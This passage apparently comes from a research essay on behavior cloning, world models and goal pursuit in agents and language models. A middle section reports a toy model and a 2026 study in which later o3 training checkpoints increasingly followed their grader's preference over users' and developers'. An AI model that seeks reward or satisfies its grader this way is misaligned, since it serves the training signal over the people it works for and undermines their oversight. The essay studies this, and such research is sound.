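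The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as bets and classifications, so it does not apply directly to mazes or robots. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on the harder case where decisions do affect the environment, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

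Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect the environment, but they vary the goal and keep the dynamics fixed. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as "reach G, then return to S". For every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

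√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To estimate how often a door opens, the observer has the agent choose between two goals. Both involve trying the door the same set number of times, but one requires it to open at most k times and the other requires it to open more than k times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the observer can tell from the agent's first move which outcome is more likely under its policy. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows how often the door typically opens. For a door that opens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 0.11 if n = 51 and 0.05 if n = 201.

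Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize or see only part of the environment, provided δ is below one half. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimizing only the immediate result of its next action does not need a model.

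These theorems apply regardless of how the agent was trained. A clone that handled enough changes or goals would therefore contain a model of its environment, just as an agent trained on a reward would. But the theorems don't show that cloning can produce such an agent, and they imply nothing about the two-door clone, which has only one task and fails after the swap.

Finding a world model in a clone would also be weak evidence that the clone pursues a goal, because a model of the environment is not a goal. In the 2025 theorem, the policy receives its goal as an outside input. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even an ordinary action policy can count as containing an implicit model.

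Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent that follows many instructions in the old building may still fail after the doors are swapped.

### Variety of experience as the source of adaptation

A clone can learn to adapt if its demonstrations are varied enough, which is the main objection to the argument from broken clones. The two-door clone that learned from both layouts and remembers its last attempt reaches the expert's goal in either one, without a reward or retraining. If its attempts within an episode count as repeated trials, it also responds to the layout as Kenton and colleagues require. Copying can therefore produce goal pursuit that carries over to changed dynamics, at least for the changes the demonstrations cover.

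A defender of the argument could reply that the experts did the adapting and the clone merely copied it. That is true, but it does not change what the clone can do after training. A better reply is that the clone's ability is narrow. If both doors were locked and a window were open, none of its recordings would show what to do, while an optimizer with a reward for reaching G could discover the window through practice. But the optimizer would need that practice, or a model that includes the window, so the comparison again gives the optimizer something the clone lacks.

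Variety in the training dynamics also helps explain some of the apparent benefit of inferring rewards in experiments. RIME's frozen policy, trained under several dynamics, sometimes did better than a policy re-optimized on a reward inferred from one environment.

Varied experience may have a similar effect when training uses a reward. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model that supports the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning is more likely to produce reward-seeking, meaning that the system reasons about how to get reward. Suppose 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments. Training can reinforce a trick at most 100 times if the trick works in only one environment, but it can reinforce a strategy that works in all of them, such as seeking reward, up to 10,000 times. This gives the general strategy an advantage only if what the system learns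 in one environment carries over to the others.

The model also suggests that the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more diverse training must be for reward-seeking to dominate at the end. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

A real training run provides evidence of such a trend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another, then tested which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often. A likely reason, given in the accompanying paper, *Measuring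 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), is that following the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function.

Like the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, this one changes what a model believes about the consequences of its actions and checks whether its behavior changes. The result supports the part of the risk argument that links goal pursuit to training on a reward. However, the goal that emerged was to satisfy the grader, which may not be what the designers intended. The study did not include a model trained only to copy equally varied demonstrations, so it cannot show how much of the effect required a reward.

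### What carries over to language models

Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a problem where the dynamics are known and fixed, so only the reward is missing. Training a language model on its own outputs therefore requires no robot or simulator, which removes one practical advantage of cloning over GAIL and AIRL.

Changes can still come from new tasks and tools. When a language model works as an agent, it reads text from programs, websites and other people, which may start responding differently to the same command. Suppose an update to a file manager makes the command that used to archive old files delete them instead. A model that has only learned how people used the old version will issue the same command. If the program prints a warning, the model can choose another command, like the two-door clone that remembers its failed attempt. Without a warning, the model has no sign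 that anything has changed, like the clone that finds itself back in S.

Pretraining a language model to predict text is a form of behavior cloning. The text comes from a huge number of authors with different goals and circumstances, so the demonstrations are far more varied than those of an expert in one maze. The model can also use the preceding text as memory. The failures of clones trained in a single environment are therefore weak evidence that large language models lack goals that carry over to new environments. Most current models have gone through reinforcement learning as well, so their behavior is not evidence of what copying alone would have produced.

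A frozen language model can also learn about a change from its input. Kenton and colleagues consider people clear examples of agents partly because it is easy to tell them that their actions will have new consequences. The same is true of a language model that follows instructions, so it could pass their test without retraining, unlike most of the policies they had in mind in 2022.

The IRL studies on language models tested whether learned rewards work for new prompts, tasks or models, while the effects of actions stayed the same. The reward that Fanconi and colleagues inferred from expert reasoning transferred to other tasks in most of their tests, so an inferred reward can be useful beyond its training data. But their method labeled the model's reasoning by checking its final answers, which supplied part of the goal. The discriminator that Damani and colleagues trained on human bug fixes,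 without such checks, learned the style of a good fix but not what makes a fix correct.

A log-policy reward like the one in *Beyond Imitation* could again cause problems for an agent that uses tools. After the file manager update, the reward would still be higher for the old command, because the people in the recordings typed it.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little, since almost any policy looks goal-directed toward its own actions. In the file manager example, it would be better to score whether the old files still exist when the model finishes, both before and after the update.
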